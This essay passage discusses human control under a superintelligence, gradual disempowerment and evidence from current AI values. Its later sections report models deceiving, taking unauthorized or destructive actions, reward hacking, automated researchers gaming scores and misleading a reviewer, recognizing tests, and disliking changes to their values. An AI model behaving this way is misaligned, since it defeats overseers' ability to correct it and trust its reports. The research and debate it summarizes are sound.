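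Suppose a benevolent superintelligence disagreed with 20% of people's decisions and overruled them in 5% of those cases. People would be free to make 99% of their own decisions, but the other 1% might include whether to settle other galaxies and whether anyone may switch the AI off.

Counting the overruled decisions can also understate the AI's control. A protector god could influence what people wanted, through the news they read and the friends they met, until they always chose what it preferred. It would then never have to overrule anyone, even though people no longer decided anything. A returned choice is real only if people could have chosen something the AI disliked and it would have let them go ahead.

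The AI could make its promise more credible by giving up the power to intervene, perhaps by dismantling the machines that enforce its rules. But then it could not stop a war or a rival superintelligence, which is the purpose of the guardrails. A compromise would let it overrule people only to prevent dangers on a published list. It would need their consent to extend the list, but they would still have to trust it to follow these limits.

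## The case against living as passengers, and what people say they want

Critics would object to living as passengers even if a benevolent superintelligence kept every promise it made to them. Some think people want control for its own sake. Others expect passengers to lose the skills and political power they would need if anything went wrong.

### Control as something people want

The economist Jakub Growiec argues in *On visions of a good future for humanity* (2026) that even a peaceful takeover by a benevolent machine could be a dystopia, because control over their own future is part of what people want. He starts from how people behave. They shape the world to suit themselves as far as they can, by surviving and having children, gathering resources, using them efficiently and looking for better ways to do all this. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steven Omohundro listed these as sub-goals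 that would help an AI system achieve almost any final goal, and Growiec thinks the list describes people equally well.

He then asks what humanity would choose if everybody could coordinate perfectly, which is how he interprets coherent extrapolated volition. He compares it to the first principal component in statistics, the single direction that accounts for most of the variation in a set of data. He sees a shared wish behind people's different ones, that humanity should command as much of the universe's matter and energy as possible, "while not being subordinated to anyone or anything else". Passengers might have whole galaxies at their disposal, but they would still be subordinate.

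The weak step in the argument is from seeking control to wanting it for its own sake. Omohundro and Bostrom listed these sub-goals because they help achieve other goals, which is also why people save money. A machine that guaranteed everyone's health, safety and income would remove many of the reasons for wanting control. There is some evidence that people would still want it. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) measured how much people valued keeping a decision rather than delegating it. A large majority valued it more than the likely payoffs could explain. But the stakes were small, and nobody has measured what people would give up for a say in the settlement of galaxies.

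Growiec's account of history also implies that humanity would lose less than he suggests if a machine took over, because in his view nobody has ever steered civilization. People, firms and governments each pursue their own advantage, and the result may be one that nobody wanted. For example, most individuals are cautious, yet humanity as a whole takes enormous risks. The Manhattan Project tested the first nuclear bomb even though, by his account, some concern remained that it might ignite the atmosphere.

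Growiec can answer that democracy, the welfare state and the rule of law have partly restrained both dictators and blind competition, and that people could go on improving these institutions. A permanent takeover would end that work. This is a good reason to object to an AI that nobody can overrule, but a much weaker reason to object to one whose plans humanity can veto. Growiec also thinks humanity can never fully know its extrapolated wishes, because it doesn't know what future technology will make possible. So he can't be certain that people would reject life as passengers if they understood it better.

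### No longer the main characters

In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that the humans of the Culture cannot be the main characters of their own civilization while the Minds are there. His objection has more to do with status than with power. He compares the Culture to C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where four children fight the White Witch alongside Aslan, an all-powerful lion. Aslan defeats her himself and could have led the armies without the children, so they aren't needed. Yudkowsky thinks the story would make more sense without the lion.

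He asks readers to imagine two versions of the same world, with equal wealth, freedom, health and lifespan. One also contains minds far more powerful than any human. He expects many people to prefer the version without those minds if neither choice required a sacrifice.

He thinks the Culture's good works don't solve the problem. They give its citizens something to be proud of, but the Minds could do the same work better and faster. Rescuing people also can't give life a lasting purpose, because one day there will be nobody left to rescue. He argues that people should change the life they lead unless it is good enough to need no further justification.

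Yudkowsky thinks the Culture's citizens should grow into Minds themselves, at whatever pace is good for them, and he finds it telling that they get no cleverer in four hundred years. Until people had grown up, a superintelligence without consciousness could look after them. It would be a tool and not a person, so it would not take anybody's place. He wants people to decide later whether to create new minds that are powerful from the start, because nobody can undo the creation of a conscious being.

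One reader replied that someone among six billion people would want to become a Mind immediately and then overshadow everyone else. To prevent this, the guardian would have to hold the fastest back until the others were ready, which the reader found an odd moral stance. Another argued that humans need something like the Minds because ambitious conquerors have destroyed so many past civilizations. A third was happy to have more powerful neighbours for the sake of diversity.

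Chess gives some reason to doubt that people lose interest in an activity once machines surpass them. Computers have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s, yet millions of people still play, and they mostly follow human champions. But Yudkowsky complains that the Culture offers plenty of difficult games and few challenges with lasting consequences. Chess has always been a game, so it can't show how people would feel if medicine, science and exploration became hobbies too.

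His alternative would also make people passengers for a time. A superintelligence without consciousness could still decide who was allowed to enhance themselves and how fast, and people who disagreed could do little about it. The arrangement might keep people from feeling like minor characters without giving them control.

### Losing the ability to steer

The computer scientist Stuart Russell is more worried about what a life of ease would do to people. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he points out that civilization has survived only because each generation taught the next. He estimates that about a hundred billion people have spent roughly a trillion years in total on learning and teaching. Once machines can both store and use this knowledge, nobody has to spend ten years training to be an engineer or a surgeon. Skipping the training may be sensible for each person, but if everybody skips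 it, humanity can no longer run its own civilization or check how the machines are running it.

Russell calls this enfeeblement and illustrates it with the film *WALL-E*, in which humanity has spent centuries on an enormous cruise ship in space. The passengers lie in moving chairs, look at screens and have almost forgotten how to walk. When the captain decides to return to Earth, the autopilot refuses because it is still following an old secret order. The captain has to struggle to his feet to switch it off. He succeeds, but he might not have after a few more centuries in the chair or against a better autopilot.

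A well-designed AI might prevent this. Russell proposes machines whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences, and in the long run people do not want to become feeble or dependent. Such a machine would therefore sometimes decline to help, as a physiotherapist makes a patient walk across the room instead of fetching things for her. Yudkowsky similarly criticizes the Minds for giving people whatever they ask for and never telling them to work it out for themselves.

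What people want today conflicts with what they want for their lives as a whole. If people can dismiss a strict AI as easily as a patient can dismiss a strict physiotherapist, they may replace it with an indulgent one, but if they can't, the AI is already deciding how they should live. Russell thinks the solution is more cultural than technical, and that people will have to learn to admire ability and independence more than comfort.

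People can lose some skills without being worse off. Most people today can't navigate by the stars or make a fire without matches, but they live better than most people who could. The abilities that matter most for passengers are the ones they need to judge what the superintelligence is doing. If nobody could understand its plans for the next galaxy, a legal right to veto them would be a formality. People might keep these abilities by enhancing their own minds or by using other AIs as advisers, though they would then have to trust the advisers.

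### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people might also become passengers without any machine seizing power. Companies replace workers and then managers with AI because it does the job better, and a company that refuses loses its customers. Governments come to collect most of their taxes from automated firms and no longer need many human soldiers or officials, so they have little reason to keep their citizens well represented. Meanwhile, machines produce more and more of what people read, watch and talk to, so they also influence what people want.

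These changes can reinforce one another. People without economic power find it harder to win votes on who should own the machines, and a culture made mostly by AI may lead them to see handing over power as admirable. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough. They say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. They add that it could end in extinction, because people need a lot of resources to live well and might lose the means to claim them.

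This sharpens the worry that a nurse lives well partly because her government needs people like her. It also challenges the usual picture of alignment. One AI may do exactly what the tax office wants, and another exactly what a bank wants. If institutions have such AIs and no longer depend on people, the whole system can drift away from human interests even if every AI does what its institution wants.

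*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that losing control is not bad in itself if decisions improve, and that not handing control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. The essay also argues that a gradual decline would leave time to respond. People would see the early stages, understand them better than anyone can today, and have powerful AI to help them. By contrast, a sudden takeover by AI, or a coup by people who control it, may be impossible to stop once it is visible.

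How convincing this is depends on whom the AI serves. An AI that pursued what humanity would want on reflection would presumably warn people that they were losing influence and help them keep it. One that served the state as an institution might not, and one that served the president personally could help him become a dictator. It is also disputed whether owning capital would protect people's economic power. They could live on income from shares in automated companies, with AI advisers to invest for them, and so keep that power. But somebody who lives entirely on capital has nothing to fall back on if the state stops protecting property, whereas a worker whose savings are stolen can still earn a wage.

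Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes the scenario as sociologically naive. He says that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and imagine a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects conflict, because people respond to what they believe is coming as well as to what has happened. Even a sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of superintelligence might cause a political upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before any superintelligence exists.

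The history of the British monarchy offers evidence for both sides. Officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he doesn't decide how much they collect or what they spend it on, so formal power can long outlive real power. But kings did notice they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed, and James II lost his throne to an invasion. People who were losing control to machines might fight too. Jedlička's criticism makes a quiet decline seem less likely, but it doesn't show that the resisters would win. Resistance that began after rulers had stopped needing workers and soldiers might achieve nothing.

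### When dependence protects people

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use a mathematical model to examine how far AI's need for people would protect people. In the model, families of AI systems compete for computing power and copy themselves. Some systems spend part of their resources on helping humans, which the paper calls alignment, while others spend everything on reproducing. Helping humans puts a system at a disadvantage unless it gets something in return that its competitors do not.

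Helping people might protect AI systems when something goes wrong. Systems in one family share software and data centres, so a single failure can disable all of them at once. People might then restore the systems that have helped them and leave the others switched off.

A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. In a normal generation, a selfish system leaves three copies and a helpful one leaves two. In one generation out of ten, a failure destroys every selfish system, while people restore each helpful one. If *f* is the fraction of helpful systems in a family, its long-run growth rate is

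*0.9 × ln(3 − f) + 0.1 × ln(f)*

A family with no helpful systems dies out at the first failure, while one with only helpful systems survives but grows slowly in normal times. The growth rate is highest when 30% of a family's systems help people (*f* = 0.3), so natural selection favours such families.

Now suppose that some of the selfish systems also recover, either because they can repair themselves or because people restore the wrong ones.

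| Share of selfish systems that recover from a failure | Share of helpful systems that selection favours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 25% or more | 0 |

Lo and Zhao find similar thresholds in their own model. Selection favours no helpfulness if people are not accurate enough at telling helpful systems from selfish ones, or if the machines become too good at recovering without people. People may also stop making the effort to tell the systems apart, since everyone benefits from helpful AI, including those who leave the checking to others.

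Even machines that remain somewhat helpful may not help enough to keep humanity alive. In the model, however, the machines' dependence on people also offers protection. Machines that cannot restore themselves at all cannot drive humanity to extinction, because a shrinking human population would weaken them too.

The model does not describe a single superintelligence that controls every copy of itself, which would have no competitors and could stay kind for as long as its goals stayed the same. The result matters more for a future with many competing AIs, where kindness is a disadvantage and the kindest systems may gradually lose ground. It also gives some support to Kulveit and colleagues, because strict human control does not solve the problem permanently. Lo and Zhao find that helpfulness imposed through restrictions tends to erode after people lift them, unless something else continues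 to reward it.

### Doing without superintelligence

Some critics of living as passengers would delay building superintelligence. Growiec would keep AI a complement to human work until somebody has proved that a superintelligence would be aligned. In economics, two things are complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable. Suppose every ten hours of machine research require one hour of human judgement. Adding machines then makes human judgement more valuable, and people can stop the research by withholding it. If machines can also supply the judgement, the research can continue without people.

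Growiec doubts that people will show such restraint. Many survey respondents fear AI, but companies continue to work towards superintelligence with the support of investors and politicians. He expects somebody to switch on a superintelligence as soon as it is possible, perhaps the head of a company who fears Google will do it first, or a politician who fears China will.

Soares accepts the case for delay but thinks that giving up superintelligence for good would lose most of the future's value. People can hold fewer than ten items in working memory, whereas a larger mind might attend to millions of complex thoughts at once and see how they relate. He thinks vast numbers of people collaborating for a very long time could do some of a superintelligence's work "the long way". But if groups could not leave and start again elsewhere when their institutions decayed, he sees a large risk that humanity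 would get stuck in a bad state and hardly use the stars.

A simple comparison shows what the disagreement turns on. Let *h* be the value of a future that humans run without superintelligence, as a share of the best attainable. Suppose an aligned superintelligence would achieve 0.9 and a misaligned one nothing. Building one then has the higher expected value if the probability of alignment, *p*, satisfies

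*0.9 × p > h*

If *h* is 0.01, as Soares's talk of orders of magnitude suggests, a 2% chance of alignment is enough to justify the gamble. If *h* is 0.3, the chance must be more than 33%. Someone who thinks ordinary human lives are already close to the best possible would demand near certainty of alignment. So would many people who care mainly about those alive now and expect to gain little from superintelligence.

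Few people face only this choice, because waiting is also possible. Even a thousand years' delay would put almost none of the reachable galaxies out of range, so a long wait is far better than either a reckless launch or a permanent ban, if people can enforce it. Soares wants humanity to take as long as it needs. But AI is software and spreads easily, and the most promising way he has heard of to stop others from building it is to use one of the first very capable systems. People would have to align that system well enough for this one task, so they could not put off all of the alignment work.

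A long delay would not satisfy all the critics either. If AI remained a useful complement for a thousand years, people would keep their leverage over governments, but they could still become feeble by leaving all the difficult thinking to machines well below superintelligence.

### What polls find

Majorities in several polls oppose building superintelligence soon. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64% thought developers should either never create superhuman AI or wait until it was provably safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. In January 2025, YouGov polled about 2,300 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI, and 60% said they would support a ban on AI "smarter than humans".

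Both organisations campaign for restrictions, which may have affected how they worded their questions. But Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found similar views in an academic study, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*. In 2023, 63% of its American respondents supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI. The second figure is evidence against the hope that the public will welcome conscious successors, although the question did not mention handing them the future.

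Many Americans share something like Russell's worry. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025, 53% expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, and 16% expected it to make them better. Half expected it to worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships, and 5% expected it to improve that ability. The survey shows that people fear losing these abilities, but it isn't evidence that they will.

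None of these polls asked people about living as passengers. The 64% includes people who would accept superintelligence once it was safe, and a person who wants a ban may expect unemployment, fraud or extinction rather than a kind machine that governs well. A survey of how people feel about losing control itself would have to describe a future in which nothing else went wrong.

The Future of Life Institute came closer with an online survey to accompany Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. The institute asked people which of his scenarios they preferred, whether humans or machines should be in control, and whether they wanted life to spread into the cosmos. Nearly 15,000 people had taken part when the institute published a count. But they chose to answer, and many had presumably read the book or visited the institute's website, so their preferences are a poor guide to the public's.

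### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone connected to it might believe she was writing a great novel while she floated in a tank. Nozick expected most people to refuse to connect, and he concluded that they want to do things, not just experience doing them. If he is right, passengers might not accept a life in which they no longer decided anything important, even if it were comfortable and pleasant.

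Most people do refuse Nozick's experience machine. When Dan Weijers gave students a version of the scenario for *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), 84% preferred reality. But this could be because they care about reality or because they dislike giving up the life they have.

Felipe De Brigard (2010) separated these explanations in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* by reversing the choice. A stranger tells you that your whole life has been a simulation because somebody connected you to the machine by mistake. You can stay connected and forget the conversation, or return to your real life. Each of 72 students read one of three versions of this scenario.

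| What the student learns about real life | Chose to stay in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| You are a prisoner in a maximum-security jail | 87% |
| You are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

In the first and third versions, about half the students chose to stay, even when the real life was glamorous. If people cared above all about living in reality, nearly everyone should have left. De Brigard thinks status quo bias, a preference for whatever one already has, explains much of this. Only about 24 students read each version, so a figure of 50% could easily be off by 20 percentage points. Even so, the difference between his results and an 84% refusal rate is too large to dismiss as chance.

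Reversing the choice also reverses the bias, so it doesn't show what people would choose without one. Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking participants whether a stranger should spend the rest of his life in a machine or in reality. The stranger has unknowingly spent half of his life in each, and has enjoyed the machine half much more. Neither option is the status quo, and the participants have no attachments of their own at stake. Their answers split almost evenly. Attachment to one's present life therefore seems to explain part of the usual refusal, but many people still prefer reality when that attachment can't be the reason.

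By Nozick's standards, a passenger's life would be much less objectionable than life in the experience machine. Her friends would be real, and if she wrote a novel, she would actually have written it. She would lack only a say in where civilization was going. So the experiments can't show whether people would agree to be passengers, but they give good reason to suspect that many would refuse mainly because they are not passengers now.

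### From present answers to considered wishes

De Brigard's method would also work for the cruise ship. Imagine people whose ancestors have lived for ten thousand years under a superintelligence that treats them well. One day it offers to give them control, but warns that wars will probably return, some diseases will be harder to cure, and people will have to spend much of their lives on committees. If most of them declined, and most people on Earth today declined the opposite exchange, neither result would be strong evidence about which life is better.

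This would not make the answers worthless. Attachment to a familiar life is partly a bias, but it is also how people value particular friends, places and projects. Somebody who refuses to exchange her children for slightly happier ones isn't making a mistake. People may likewise reasonably value a self-governing civilization because it is theirs, and their descendants aboard the ship may reasonably value something else.

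Polls also matter because they show whether people consent to the risks of superintelligence, however well they would choose after reflection. If 60% of the public do not want anyone to build a superintelligence, a company that builds one imposes an enormous risk on people who have refused it. The company can't excuse itself by predicting that they would have agreed if they had known more, just as a surgeon can't use that excuse to operate on a conscious patient who says no.

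To learn what people want on reflection, researchers would have to give them more time to think than a survey allows, present the best arguments on each side, and have them consider the choice both as people who have control and as passengers. If most still wanted to keep control after that, it would be much better evidence for Growiec's claim than the way people compete for resources today. If their answers still depended on which position they started from, there would be no coherent wish for a superintelligence to carry out. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, it should then keep both options open, neither making people passengers permanently nor forbidding them to become passengers.

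## What present AI systems show about the values superintelligence might have

Soares expects training to give a superintelligence goals that barely overlap with human ones. Grace expects a much smaller mismatch, and Christiano expects training to leave the AI with at least a little concern for people. These are predictions about what training does, so experiments on existing AI can partly test them. Most such experiments use language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing and are then trained further in how to behave.

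People who disagree about AI risk often disagree about predictions like these. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that the two sides differ mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence could narrow disagreements of that kind. Values probably matter more in disagreements about what to do with the galaxies, which the study did not cover.

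### What models say they prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. One outcome was getting a pet parrot, and another was AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question several times and swapped the order of the options, because a model may favour whichever comes first. Then they looked for a set of scores that would explain the choices. If outcome *x* has an average score *μₓ* with a spread of *σₓ*, and *y* likewise, the model should choose *x* with probability

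*P = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )*

where *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. If both spreads are 1 and *x* scores 1 point higher on average, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time. The better such scores predict a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

The scores fitted larger models better, and several other measures also changed with capability:

| Measure | Trend in more capable models |
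|---|---|
| Circular preferences (*x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, *z* over *x*) | Fell below 1% in the largest |
| Similarity between different models' rankings | Rose |
| Liking for power gained by force | Fell sharply, with some exceptions |
| Liking for other kinds of power | Moderate, with no trend |
| Acceptance of changes to their own values | Fell |

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models' rankings become more alike because developers train the models on much the same data. If so, training on human writing moves a machine's values in a particular direction, which counts against the idea that those values could be almost anything. But it also gives less reason to hope that several superintelligences would restrain one another, since they might all share the same faults.

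The last row of the table supports the pessimists. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and larger models disliked such futures more when the original preference was strong. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect this of any system that cares about its goals. However, the models were only answering questions, and the researchers say the answers do not show that current models actively resist changes. The researchers also retrained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly based on US census data. This reduced its political bias, even on new questions, so people can still change these models' stated preferences.

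### Trading one life for another

The same method gives exchange rates between lives. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, treated one Japanese life as worth roughly ten American ones. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. If someone asked the model directly, its answer might be that it doesn't value one country's people above another's, so the pattern appears only across many choices.

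Such a bias looks like a near miss, because the model has the right kind of concern with the wrong weights. How much damage it would do depends on how value grows with numbers. Mazeika and colleagues found that the value a model puts on *N* lives in group *X* usually fits the curve

*U = a ln(N) + b*

where *a* and *b* are constants for that group. Suppose *a* is the same for two groups, and their values of *b* differ enough to produce the ten-to-one exchange rate. One more life in a group of *N* then adds about *a ÷ N*, whatever *b* is. A machine that maximized the sum for both groups would therefore keep them equal in size, despite its bias. If value instead rose in proportion to numbers, it would give everything to the favoured group. The first case leaves most of the value intact and the second loses half of humanity, though the exchange rate is the same in both. Nobody knows whether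 the curve would hold for the 10³⁸ minds that a superintelligence could create.

### Whether the preferences are real

Later studies support the basic finding but make it harder to interpret. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. The fitted scores correctly predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every model and subject area. But the paper also reports that outcomes a model claims to prefer can fail to work as incentives. This matters because a superintelligence would shape the far future through its actions, which its stated preferences may not predict.

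*Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests models' preferences by changing the statements step by step. A model that prefers a small tax to a large one, for example, should rank a medium tax between them. On these tests, current models are substantially less coherent than earlier work suggested, and the paper recommends some scepticism about "emergent values" until models pass almost every time. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) compares different ways of asking six models what things are worth in dollars. No model's answers fitted a single scale of value, and rephrasing the question sometimes reversed which offer a model appeared to prefer. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) finds that models also rank countries differently depending on the context in which they are deployed.

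These results are compatible with the original ones because a model's answers can reflect one consistent set of preferences on one type of question and a different, equally consistent set on another. It is therefore too early to say that GPT-4o is selfish, or that a model whose answers disfavor coercion would refuse to use it. The evidence fits Christiano's picture of a messy collection of preferences better than that of a single alien goal. A more capable system might make these preferences more consistent, and we can't tell from current models' answers which ones it would keep.

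### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often adapt a finished model to a task with extra training, called fine-tuning. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write computer code with security flaws, and the models became misaligned in ways unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives the reported rate of misaligned responses as roughly 20% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the more recent GPT-4.1.

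The apparent purpose of the training strongly affects how broadly misalignment spreads. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. One explanation is that a model treats its training examples as evidence about the sort of person who would write them. Somebody who secretly puts flaws into other people's code is probably untrustworthy in other ways, so the model imitates an untrustworthy person everywhere. Another explanation is that the adjustments that teach a model to write bad code happen to change parts of the network that also govern other behaviour.

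Whichever is right, the bad character seems to be in the model before fine-tuning starts. The paper identifies a small set of internal patterns common to four unrelated kinds of bad training data. Blocking these patterns during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, and injecting them into an untouched model produced it. Spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects made the misalignment worse.

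Yudkowsky and Soares can cite this as another case of training producing something nobody asked for. Grace can respond that the result was recognizably human, unlike a desire for titanium cubes, since the model had apparently learned about untrustworthy people from human writing. This supports the prediction of a near miss, but a machine that imitates a villain may be the kind of near miss Tomasik fears most.

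Betley's team supplied the bad data on purpose, which developers would not do. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites evidence that the same problem can follow from reward hacking, in which a system exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task properly. This has happened in the kind of training companies use for their products. The paper adds that training a model to contradict its beliefs can also cause misalignment.

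*Knowingly Wrong* also describes models in which the usual remedies only hid the problem. Researchers diluted the bad data with harmless data, gave the models harmless training afterwards, or told them during training that the bad behaviour was wanted. The models then did well in general tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training. A superintelligence could likewise do well in tests and then misbehave in a situation they didn't cover.

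### What developers report about their newest models

Developers publish a "system card" with a major model describing how they tested it. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". AI agents built by leading developers repeatedly took unauthorized actions during 2026. Anthropic cited its greater uncertainty after such incidents when it raised the rating from "very low" in its *System Card* (2026) for two other models three weeks earlier.

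The rating describes how dangerous current models are, which depends on more than their values. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the company would very likely have noticed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. Only the second claim is about values. A superintelligence would presumably be very good at acting covertly, and safeguards designed for today's models might not stop it. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that a model's tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

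The behavioural results are encouraging. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores so far on an automated audit of thousands of simulated scenarios, and that it was much less likely than other recent models to overstep its limits or do things that are hard to reverse. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A system that stays within its instructions can therefore still carry out harmful ones. METR (2026), an outside organisation that tested the model before release, examined how far it could speed up AI research but did not try to assess its alignment, so its work does not independently confirm Anthropic's results.

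Grace would predict these scores, since ordinary training seems to have produced a mostly well-behaved system. They are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, who would also expect a machine to behave well while it has nothing to gain from behaving badly.

OpenAI had a worse result in the same month, when internal tests found more deceptive behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra than in its predecessor. The company therefore shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model did not always disclose accurately what it had done, and that it sometimes went beyond its authorized task without checking first. OpenAI has not said which tests it used, though Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* mentions two safety evaluations on which the new model did worse than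 its predecessor.

The model had also become better at complex tasks and less likely to give up before finishing. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the difficulty of getting an agent to push through obstacles while staying inside its limits. A system that has learned to overcome obstacles can treat a limit as another obstacle. This fits the thesis that most goals give reasons to gather resources and resist interference, and it shows that a more capable model can be less well aligned. It doesn't show that Astra had alien goals, because Astra apparently overreached to finish work that people had given it. OpenAI also noticed the fault and could still withhold the model.

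### AI that corrects other AI

Developers may soon hand much of this repair work to AI systems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them work on ten alignment failures in small models. The failures included deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Each researcher read earlier work, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip and used the score to plan its next attempt.

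Chen and colleagues scored each method by what share of the gap between the original model and perfect performance it closed. For each failure, they took the geometric mean over three to five tests, so a method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero. This guards against the harmful trade-offs in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. This precaution seems to have mattered, because methods that the machines developed against a single test did not generalize.

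With several tests, the leading method for each of the ten failures beat the original model on a further test that the automated researchers had never seen. The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the failures. For each of the seven, the automated researchers found a better method than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the automated researchers, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the automated score is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

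In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and with only about 2,400 training examples, the trained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. This trial is the part of the study most relevant to superintelligence, because people will probably need weaker AI to help align stronger AI. The result favours the optimists, and suggests that people may be able to reduce known faults with fairly few resources once they can measure them.

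Monitoring caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most cases, a machine resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score by chance, but a few machines tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve their methods. None of the methods the team reported came from this cheating. Chen and colleagues note that their machines were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that machines that tried harder might tamper with the scoring.

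They also limit their claim to failures that existing tests can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why this limit matters. It argues that important parts of alignment research have no clear measure of success, so automated work on them could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor machines notice, leaving developers wrongly confident. The errors could also build up if each generation of AI aligned the next. If every handover had an independent 95% chance of preserving the intended values, the chance of preserving them through ten handovers would be about 60%.

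### Behaviour under supervision

All these results come from systems that people could watch, correct or switch off. A superintelligence that controlled a galaxy would not need anyone's approval or fear anyone's punishment, so only its values would restrain it. Good conduct under supervision is poor evidence of how it would behave with that much power.

Some models already recognize that they are being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did so at significant rates, though it did not always mention this in its reasoning. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing this awareness in another model made some kinds of misaligned behaviour modestly more common. Test scores can therefore make a model look better aligned than it is.

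Passing an audit is weaker evidence of good values if a system with bad values can recognize the audit. Suppose a developer thinks a new system is equally likely to have good or bad values, and that a good one passes an audit 99% of the time. If a bad system fails to recognize the audit and passes 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability of good values from 50% to 83%. If it recognizes the audit and passes 90% of the time, a pass raises the probability to only 52%. A longer audit of the same kind would help little if the system recognized every part of it.

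Some flaws would stay hidden even if a system never tried to deceive anyone. The mind without boredom that Yudkowsky imagines would behave normally while it could still find better experiences. Current tests cover code, conversations and office work, where such a mind might look like an excellent assistant.

The gap between present systems and superintelligence also limits the pessimists' evidence. An agent that oversteps its limits to finish a task may be responding to training that rewards finished tasks, and a system with a galaxy's resources would have less need to overstep them. If future training relies more on rewards for results and less on human writing, superintelligence could have less in common with people than today's models do. The good and bad behavior of today's models would then be an unreliable guide to its values.

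Examining a model's internal activity could reveal more about its values than observing its behavior. Mazeika and colleagues found that they could partly predict a model's preferences from this activity, and did so more accurately in larger models. Anthropic used similar methods to study cases in which Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and found evidence that the model was aware it was overstepping at the time. If that reading is right, the model could tell right from wrong in these cases but took the actions anyway.

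## Whether early choices settle the cosmic future for good

The values of the first superintelligence will determine what happens to distant galaxies only if they last for billions of years, and only if nobody else would otherwise have used the same galaxies. History gives little reason to expect values to last. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and even successful empires have changed beyond recognition within a few centuries. The argument that AI could break this pattern depends on machines being able to do things that human rulers could not.

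### How machines could preserve a goal

Lock-in is a state in which nobody can any longer change the values that govern the future. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how AI of roughly human ability could cause it, without any superintelligence. If the world's main powers agreed on a constitution and wanted it to last, they would have to preserve its meaning, keep the AI that enforces it loyal, and stop anyone else from interfering.

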